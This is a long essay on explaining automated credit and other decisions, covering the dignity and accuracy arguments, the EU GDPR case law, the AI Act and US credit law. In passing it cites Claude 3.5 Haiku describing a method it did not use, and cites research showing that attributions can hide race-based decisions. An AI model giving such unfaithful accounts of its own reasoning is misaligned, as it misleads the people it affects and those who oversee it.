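Lotteries are a problem for the argument from dignity. A school that allocates places by lot gives the losing children no reason that is specific to them, yet few parents think the draw treats any child as an object. A defender could fairly reply that everyone understands how a lottery works and knows that each child had the same chance, but would then be accepting that a general account of the procedure can sometimes be enough.

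A faithful explanation can also make the insult worse. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because people who shop late at night default more often. The reason is accurate, but she may well resent it more than silence. She wanted the lender to judge her by considerations she could accept as relevant. Dignity therefore supports a demand for good reasons at least as much as a demand for explanations.

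### Human deciders are opaque too

If opacity defeats people's interest in understanding decisions, the problem is centuries old, because human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. One researcher they quote says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. No loan officer would give this as a reason in a letter, and many would be unaware of their bias.

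Zerilli and colleagues accept that there should be a right to explanation but object to extending it to a system's "innards". In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. No judge could meet that standard if it meant describing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues prefer what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends don't need to know about her neurons to understand why. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should be at a similar level, and that suitable methods already exist.

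Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that the worry was always that AI is opaque in a very different way from people, not that it is less transparent. Most applicants have some idea of how loan officers go wrong, for example by favouring people like the officers themselves, and can look out for it, but they have no comparable idea of how a network with a billion weights goes wrong. This familiarity with people can also mislead. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people accept unexplained human decisions partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

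Lazar's better reply is that institutions can explain decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. A bank can show what evidence its loan officer had, which policy she applied and whether she treated similar applicants alike. Her stated reason may be a rationalisation, but it still commits the bank to applying it consistently. If she says the applicant had too much debt, her manager can ask why she approved someone with more debt last week. A bank can test the reasons given for its network's decisions in the same way, by looking for applicants with more debt whom the network approved.

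Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should have to trace every hidden layer before using a model. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and think that holding algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than people is justified in some situations. But the argument for intelligible decisions doesn't need a double standard, since a bank that couldn't explain why its human staff refused people would be open to the same complaint. Zerilli and colleagues were too optimistic, though, about the available methods. A feature attribution resembles a person's stated reason, and Slack and colleagues showed a year later that a deployer can use one to hide the fact that a model decides by race.

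### When accuracy matters more

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue that reliability can matter more than understanding. On this view, a patient should choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

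Explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation. He also warns that always preferring simpler but less accurate models could lead to deaths.

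A well-known network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers used the case to argue for models they could read and correct. London responds that the network accurately predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. Testing has to cover the exact decision the hospital will use the model for. But someone had to notice the odd result for asthma before anyone could ask whether the test was the right one, and such results are much easier to notice in a readable model.

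Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer London by his own standard, which is benefit to patients. They argue that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if doctors and patients interpret it well, and that doctors may reasonably prefer a system they understand. A less accurate model could then save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread.

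Lazar doubts that the medical example carries over to most uses of power. Medical treatments are tested in trials, patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Lenders have the same problem, because an applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default. A bank could test its model's accuracy by lending to a random sample of the people the model would reject, but its interests would still conflict with the applicants'. Patients can also decline treatment, whereas someone refused by every bank can't opt out of the decision.

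### Interpretability as a means

A lender could accept all of this and still deny that anyone needs to interpret its model. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. There may be other ways to get those things, so it is a mistake to treat interpretability as the goal.

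Discrimination is her best case, since a regulator can look for it by comparing approval rates, without explaining any decision. Reliability is another case, because, as Huang and Grote point out, developers can establish it without understanding the model, by checking its track record on cases where they know the outcome. Experts do this work, and the public can rely on them much as it relies on scientists. But the track record stops being a good guide if conditions change, or if the model has learned a quirk of the old data.

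Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from the reasons that support it. A judge may begin with a hunch, as long as the judgment contains sound legal reasons. Górski wants lenders to justify their refusals in the same way, because he thinks technical explanations often give borrowers too much detail. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both counterfactual explanations and transparency leave citizens dependent on experts and officials. She wants governments to justify whole systems by standards that the public has set through politics.

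Krishnan's objection is strong against anyone who wants to trace hidden layers for its own sake. It is weaker against Vredenburgh and Lazar, who mostly ask for rules, reasons and evidence about the system, so they disagree with Krishnan less than a reader would expect from the titles.

Her alternatives work least well for an individual with an unusual file. If a bank's audits show that 99% of its refusals are correct, 1,000 of every 100,000 refused applicants should have got a loan. A refused applicant can't learn from the audit whether she is one of them. A justification may not help her either, because a bank that looks for a respectable reason after the fact will often find one, even if the network responded to something else. Lazar adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification.

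### A lender that is never wrong

The interest in correcting decisions and the interest in understanding them usually go together. To separate them, imagine a lender whose model is always right. Everyone the model approves repays, and everyone it refuses would have defaulted. Nobody can explain any of the model's outputs, even roughly. The lender refuses a woman who wants €10,000 to buy a van and start a delivery business.

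She has no mistake to correct, so a large part of the case for explaining the refusal disappears. An explanation could still help her plan. She knows that she would have defaulted, but not whether the problem was her income, the business or the price of the van. Economists could tell her why borrowers in general default, but nobody could tell her whether those reasons applied to her.

The lender can even give her a true and relevant reason, namely that she would not have repaid. This reason justifies the refusal without explaining how the model predicted it. It is harder to say whether the reason respects her dignity, because it concerns her in particular but she has no way to examine it or argue with it.

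She can still object to the lender's policy, however, because even a correct prediction does not determine what the lender should do. Suppose she would default at 18% interest but repay at 8%. The model is right about the loan on offer, but the lender chose the rate. Or suppose she would default because local firms refuse to hire a driver of her race. Denying her the loan then adds to the firms' injustice, even though the prediction is correct. To make either complaint, she needs to know the lender's terms and policy, but not how the network works.

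Lazar would still be suspicious. He writes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The comparison fits this case poorly if the woman can go to another bank. But if every bank uses the same model, the model's owner controls who can borrow, and a perfect record does not show that anyone gave the owner that power.

Nobody could know that the record was perfect, either. To check the refusals, the lender would have to lend to people the model would refuse. If it lent to 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and every one defaulted, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than roughly 0.03% of the model's refusals were wrong. That would still allow for about 30 wrong refusals in every 100,000, and the woman with the delivery business could reasonably ask whether hers was one of them.

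The demand for an explanation of each decision therefore depends heavily on models making mistakes. Real lenders' models make many, so the demand still applies to them. But a more accurate model would weaken the case for individual explanations without weakening the case for public control over the lender's policy.

### *Ligue des droits humains*

This argument has a legal counterpart in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the right to an effective remedy. Someone who can't find out what to complain about can make little use of the right to go to court. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice applied this reasoning to air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19).

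Under an EU directive, airlines must pass their booking records to the authorities, who compare them with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers to examine more closely for links to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law that implemented the directive. The Court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention. It added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. This could deprive her of her right to an effective remedy under Article 47, especially if she wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory. Górski cites the judgment for this point.

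The Court excluded the system rather than ordering the authorities to use it and explain its results afterwards. The judgment therefore supports the part of the moral argument that says institutions should stop using a system they cannot make intelligible. It gives much less support to a right to a post-hoc explanation, which is what people usually mean by a right to explanation and what the statutory rights in EU law mostly concern.

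The Court's concern about remedies also applies to networks with fixed weights. If one flagged a passenger and nobody could say why, she would find it just as hard to challenge the decision in court. A bank could still point out that the Court was interpreting a directive about air travel, and that it ruled out systems that change their own criteria, which none of the banks in the European supervisors' workshops allowed.

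## The right to explanation in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data, including lenders in the EU. Lawyers argued for years over whether it contains a right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in its preamble, and the binding articles use vaguer words.

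### What the articles provide

The GDPR calls the decision subject a "data subject" and the organisation responsible for the processing, usually the deployer, a "controller". Five passages of the GDPR matter here, and all of them appear in the leading judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

| Passage | Key words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The controller must volunteer this when it obtains someone's data, or soon after |
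| Article 15(1)(h) | The same words | The person can ask for the information herself, even after a decision |
| Article 22(1) | "a decision based solely on automated processing" | A restriction on such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects |
| Article 22(3) | "to obtain human intervention", "to contest the decision" | Safeguards for some of the automated decisions that remain lawful |
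| Recital 71 | "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | An explanation, as one more safeguard |

Article 22(2) allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to the contract and consent cases. They include the right to express one's point of view, but not a right to an explanation. Recital 71 does include one, but recitals are part of the preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot create rights by themselves.

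As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of January 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated means, and an EU directive of 1995 extended this restriction to other decisions.

### The dispute of 2016–2018

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, started the dispute in 2016 with a paper on the GDPR's consequences for machine learning. They wrote that the new law would in effect create a right to explanation, citing the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Recital 71. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

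Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with a paper whose title announced that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only a general explanation. Their reading rested on three points about the text:

- The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the article on automated decisions. The final law mentions it only in the recital, so the legislators had considered a binding right and dropped it.
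- Articles 13 and 14 require the information around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 uses the same words, so it should mean the same thing. It also refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests a forecast.
- The 1995 directive had already given people a right to know the "logic involved", and national courts had read it narrowly. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret.

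Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered them later in 2017. They emphasized the word "meaningful", arguing that the information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and help her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a complete description of it can work out each decision.

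That last argument holds for the toy loan network, because an applicant who receives its three formulas can calculate her own score of zero. But a bank with a billion-weight network cannot give her a description that is both complete and usable. If the bank tells her that the network predicts late payment from her transactions, she will understand but still be unable to work out her score. The distinction that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew therefore matters most for the models that started the debate. The argument from purpose, which the CJEU eventually adopted, does not depend on the size of the model.

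### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU first had to rule on which decisions Article 22 covers. A consumer in Germany, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, and that the lenders made the decisions.

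If that argument had succeeded, neither company would have had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, and the lender that did make one probably could not explain the calculation.

The Court closed this gap in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The bank still sets the cut-off, but the score legally counts as the decision, so the duty to explain falls on the scoring company, which has the information.

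The Court also read Article 22(1) as a ban in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. European data protection authorities had taken the same view in their 2017 guidelines.

It set no threshold for "draws strongly", and refusal rates alone will not provide one. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores. It may be following the score, or its staff may be looking at incomes and debts that would have led them to refuse the same people anyway. Finding out which would require comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores, or asking whether the bank would have approved a particular applicant with a better score.

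### How much a human has to do

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person review the model's output before a decision is made. The disputes over Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts are mainly about how much that person has to do.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that three practices were automated decisions: temporarily deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and deactivating them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The reason was the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL, France's data protection authority, received the original complaint in 2020 from a human rights organisation representing more than 170 drivers, and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Drivers with blocked accounts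 cannot take rides or earn money through the app, so the effect was clearly significant.

The practices dated from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The number is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law. Uber's denial matters more, because permanent deactivations would fall outside Article 22 if staff really decided on them, but the finding on temporary ones would stand.

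The word "solely" is easy to apply when no human is involved, but an earlier Dutch case was harder. Drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued the company, which replied that a specialist team had reviewed the software's warnings before acting. The Amsterdam district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court described the staff's part as little more than symbolic and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

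The appeal court's approach fits the 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review". PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance went further, requiring reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

It can be difficult to show that a reviewer meets this standard. A loan officer might check 5,000 automated refusals in a year and reverse none. The model may have been right every time, or she may have been clicking "confirm" without reading the files. The bank could test this by adding files with obvious errors, such as another person's debts, and counting how many she catches. If she catches most of them, she is probably reading the files.

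If a bank officer genuinely reviews each decision, however, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses the guarantee of information about the logic involved. Article 15(1)(h) requires that information "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies. The applicant can talk to the officer, but the officer may not know why the network gave her a low score. Under *SCHUFA*, an outside agency's score can still count as a decision if the officer draws strongly on it. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to a bank's own model, because a bank that scores its own applicants cannot shift responsibility to another company.

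### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to sign or extend the contract with a customer, CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the agency had already given enough information, although the agency had told her nothing new.

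What it had told her was odd. Its information, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, though the operator had just turned her down as a bad risk for €10 a month. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that this did not describe the profile behind the refusal. It appointed an expert, who listed what CK needed as a minimum:

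- the data about her that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges of data that receive the same value.

The expert added that the agency should supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result.

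Like Selbst and Powles, the judges reasoned mainly that people cannot fully use their right to contest automated decisions until they understand the reasons for them. The judges cited Recital 71 as support but based the right to an explanation on Article 15, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that a recital alone could not establish it. However, the judges rejected the main conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi by ruling that the right covers the result as well as the mechanism. They did not discuss the three scholars' point about "envisaged" consequences.

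The phrase "procedure and principles" comes from the Czech and Polish versions of the law. All official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the judges compared them. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word that translates as "procedure" and the Polish has one that translates as "principles". The word for "meaningful" also varied, from "useful" in Dutch to "relevant" in Romanian. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and intelligible to the person.

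The judges then ruled out two ways of complying. A controller cannot just hand over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", and it cannot describe every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A lender therefore could not comply by sending applicants only a file of weights, and the formula on the expert's list would not be enough by itself. The ruling does not stop a controller from sending a formula together with a readable explanation. Controllers must explain the process even when it is complex.

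The provisional English text requires that the person can understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A list of inputs would satisfy the narrower wording, but it would not explain any "procedure and principles actually applied", so the press release's wording fits the rest of the judgment better.

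For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in the same year that they denied that the right existed. Providing this information does not guarantee compliance, because the Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient, and another court might want more.

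A controller can no longer decide on its own to refuse an explanation because of trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever a business secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit this. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe withheld the weighting behind Eric Loomis's score from both him and the judge.

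The person who receives the explanation still has little means of checking it. CK noticed a problem only because the agency had described her as an excellent customer. If the agency had sent a less favourable but equally inaccurate account, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. The Court ordered the agency to explain the difference between the two results, and a court can now demand the underlying material, but someone has to suspect an error before asking a court to look for one.

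National courts have begun to apply the ruling. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with the ruling, Rijo reports. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land.

### What a deployer of a deep network could say

Suppose an EU bank decides on small loans automatically, using a network that reads account transactions in nearly raw form. Nobody at the bank can trace a refusal through the hidden layers. Could it comply? It might send a rejected applicant something like this:

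> We used only the last twelve months of transactions in your current account to estimate how likely you are to fall more than 60 days behind on this loan. A computer model that learned from the accounts of earlier borrowers put the likelihood at 9%, and we refuse loans above 6%. We then ran the model again with changes to your records. Without the two returned direct debits in March, the result was 5%, and we would have approved the loan. With €300 more income a month, it was 8%, and we would still have refused.

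A court would probably accept this letter. It identifies the data, describes the procedure from the transactions to the cut-off, and reports how changes would have affected the result. It also serves the purpose the CJEU gave for the right, since the applicant now knows what to contest if the two debits bounced because of the bank's own mistake. The bank obtained the comparisons by running the model it actually uses, so they are true of that model, whatever happens in its hidden layers.

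The letter is weaker on "principles". It shows that two returned debits made the difference, but not which factors generally affect the network's decisions, which the bank does not know. The bank chose which changes to try, and it might have found that a different address would have led to an approval and left that out of the letter. A careful judge could ask for a record of every comparison the bank ran, under the procedure for trade secrets if necessary.

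Other kinds of post-hoc explanation fit the judgment less well because of its words "actually applied". The bank never applied LIME's simpler formula to anyone. SHAP's attributions come from the model's own scores, but the letter would also have to name the reference customer behind them. The worst choice would be to have a language model write the letter by reconstructing sensible reasons for the refusal. Those reasons might have played no part in the decision, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, a correct method that it had not used.

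A refusal is harder to explain when no intelligible change to the applicant's data would reverse it. The bank might remove the returned debits, raise the income and lower the spending, and find that the network still refuses. The network approves only when the times of forty card payments are shifted by a few hours each. The bank could report this accurately, but the applicant would learn nothing she could use, and the network's complexity does not excuse the bank from explaining the decision. The CJEU did not discuss what a bank should do in this situation. The bank's realistic options would be to use a simpler model for such cases or to have its staff make the decision themselves.

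The judgment therefore mainly requires the bank to test its actual model on the person's actual file and report the results truthfully. Nobody has to interpret a deep network's hidden layers, so the requirement is less demanding than the phrase "right to explanation" may suggest. The line between a general and a specific explanation is still unsettled in practice. The Dutch authority opened a consultation on it in April 2026 with a draft that also covers how far trade secrets limit disclosure.

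### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU laws on data and technology. It would reword Article 22 to list the conditions under which an organisation may make automated decisions, rather than state a person's right not to be subject to them. The three conditions would still be contract, law and consent, so the change would make little difference to a court that already reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions.

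The Commission's proposed addition to the contract condition matters more. At present, an organisation relying on this condition must show that the automated decision is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could decide instead. Under the Commission's text, the possibility of a human decision would no longer count against automation. PPC Land writes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That is right about necessity, but the Commission would keep the safeguards in Article 22(3), so drivers could still have demanded human intervention and contested a deactivation.

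The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already gone further. Rijo reports that since February 2026, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they use especially sensitive data.

The Commission would also narrow the right of access. Organisations could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The change would probably not have affected CK, because she wanted to understand an automated decision about her. Someone gathering evidence for a pay claim would be at greater risk of a refusal or a charge. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, as netzpolitik.org notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

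The Council, which represents the member states, seems less willing to change Article 22. An early draft of its position dropped the Commission's restructuring of that article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that welcomed the change. The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026. White's summary in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions neither Article 22 nor the right of access. The Council may have left both unchanged, but a summary of the main points could also omit a smaller change.

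In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects the Parliament to adopt its position in February. It cannot begin negotiations with the Council until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site that publishes GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current articles apply as the CJEU has interpreted them. Even the Commission's proposal would keep the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15, so a bank that uses a deep network would still have to provide this information.

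## Duties to explain in credit law and the EU AI Act

If a loan officer really reads each file, the GDPR may no longer guarantee a refused applicant an explanation. Three other laws can still require someone to explain the refusal, but they differ in what triggers the duty and what the explanation must contain.

| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
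| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal or similar "adverse action", however the lender reached it | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

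### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its obligations concern systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

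Under Article 86, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if it used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must also believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she does not have to prove the harm before asking.

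The main difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose an employer's model ranks 400 job applications and a recruiter reads the top 30. The recruiter reads the application ranked 25th, with its rank shown beside it, and decides against an interview. A human made that decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, but Article 86 can. The employer would have to tell the applicant that the ranking determined which applications the recruiter opened, and that the recruiter could see her rank.

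It is less clear whether the employer must explain why the model ranked her 25th. Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision and does not mention the system's logic. If the recruiter rejected her because she lacked a required licence, her rank hardly matters. But if the recruiter rejected her because of her rank, an employer that tells her only "you were 25th" has named the main element but hasn't meaningfully explained it. The employer should have to explain more about the model when the recruiter relied on it more.

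Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to determine which post-hoc methods suit the Act's various duties. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, revising all of ChatGPT's initial estimates. SHAP got 5 for leaving out only irrelevant features, and LIME got 2. The 5 seems too high, since SHAP can give a value of zero to a debt that led a lender to refuse someone a loan. Sovrano and colleagues warn that high scores do not prove legal compliance.

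The restriction to Annex III also leaves gaps. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg et al., 2026) describes a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, which helps coordinators choose whom to move when beds run out. A patient who is moved might want an explanation, but her right to one could depend on which annex covers the software. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, but Article 86 does not extend to the many medical systems that the Act treats as high-risk because they are regulated products under Annex I.

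### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but hardly anyone can use it yet. Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended, sets that date for the whole Act, with exceptions. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote one exception to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions mentions it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

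The obstacle is Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market. For a high-risk system in use before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to "operators" only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The Act defines operators to include deployers, so an employer using an Annex III system today can argue that Article 86 does not bind it unless someone significantly redesigns the system after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

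An applicant could object that the amending regulation's preamble describes this grace period as time for providers to certify their products, whereas Article 86 protects the people affected and burdens deployers far less. That is a fair point about the purpose, but a preamble cannot override the word "operators". The employer could add that the rules that make a system "high-risk" are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply either. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the rules for Annex III systems at December 2027 and does not list Article 86 among the milestones for August 2026.

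The grace period could last a long time, because it covers a type of system and not just individual copies. If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in 2027, a copy that an employer buys in 2029 is still covered, provided the design has not changed significantly. Retraining a network on newer data changes its weights and may change whom it rejects, but it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in design.

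### Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive

Consumers in the EU who apply for credit have a newer and more useful right under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. As Górski points out, this is a much lower bar than the GDPR's, even after the *SCHUFA* judgment extended Article 22 to scores on which a lender draws strongly. A bank that uses a computer to score applicants is now covered even if an officer reads every file.

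The duty can apply whether the bank uses AI, such as a deep network, or just a table of points. A customer can ask how the bank assessed her even if she got the loan.

The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the "logic and risks" of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. The GDPR does not mention risks. A lender might have to tell an applicant, for example, that its model is less accurate for people with short payment histories or sometimes misreads the text of a bank transfer.

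The word "logic" is as vague in the directive as in the GDPR. Górski notes that it could mean anything from a bare notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. He cites rulings in which an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian administrative court required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor, not its effect in the individual case. But he treats the GDPR's similar wording as a guide to the directive. On that approach, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* standard, which requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", should also apply to the directive, and general weights would no longer be enough.

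An explanation under Article 18(8) could also expose a breach of Article 18(3), which requires lenders to base assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If a bank truthfully reports that its network rejected an applicant because of the times of day she used her card, she can question whether those times are relevant financial information.

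A directive binds member states, so a borrower normally has to rely on the national law that implements it. That law may add little detail. Muller notes in a presentation that Germany's draft bill left the obligation to explain credit decisions unspecified.

### Where Article 86 gives way

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the directive covers it. This is nearly right for an ordinary consumer loan, where a lender does not have to write two explanations of the same assessment.

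The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 is excluded only where another right provides the same protection. This matters for the woman who wanted a loan for her delivery business. She is a natural person, so a system that scores her is on the Annex III list, but she is borrowing for a business, so she is not a consumer and the Consumer Credit Directive does not protect her. If the refusal was fully automated, she can use Article 15 of the GDPR. If a loan officer decided with the help of a score, Article 86 may be the only one of these EU rights she has, once her lender's system falls under the Act.

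Article 86 may add something even for consumers, because it concerns the decision and not just the assessment of creditworthiness covered by Article 18(8). A bank might find an applicant creditworthy and still refuse her because it has stopped lending in her region, following a recommendation from the same AI system. An explanation of the assessment alone would leave out the reason for the refusal.

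*Déjà vu?* (2025) finds that Article 86 complements the protection people have under Article 22 of the GDPR. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, similarly thinks that the directive's rules are incomplete without the GDPR and the AI Act. Both views fit the text better than a complete exclusion does.

### Specific reasons in US law

The United States required lenders to give reasons for their decisions long before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has entitled applicants to the specific reasons for an adverse action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and citing internal policy or a low score is not enough. The duty applies whether the lender uses a deep network or a human clerk to make the decision.

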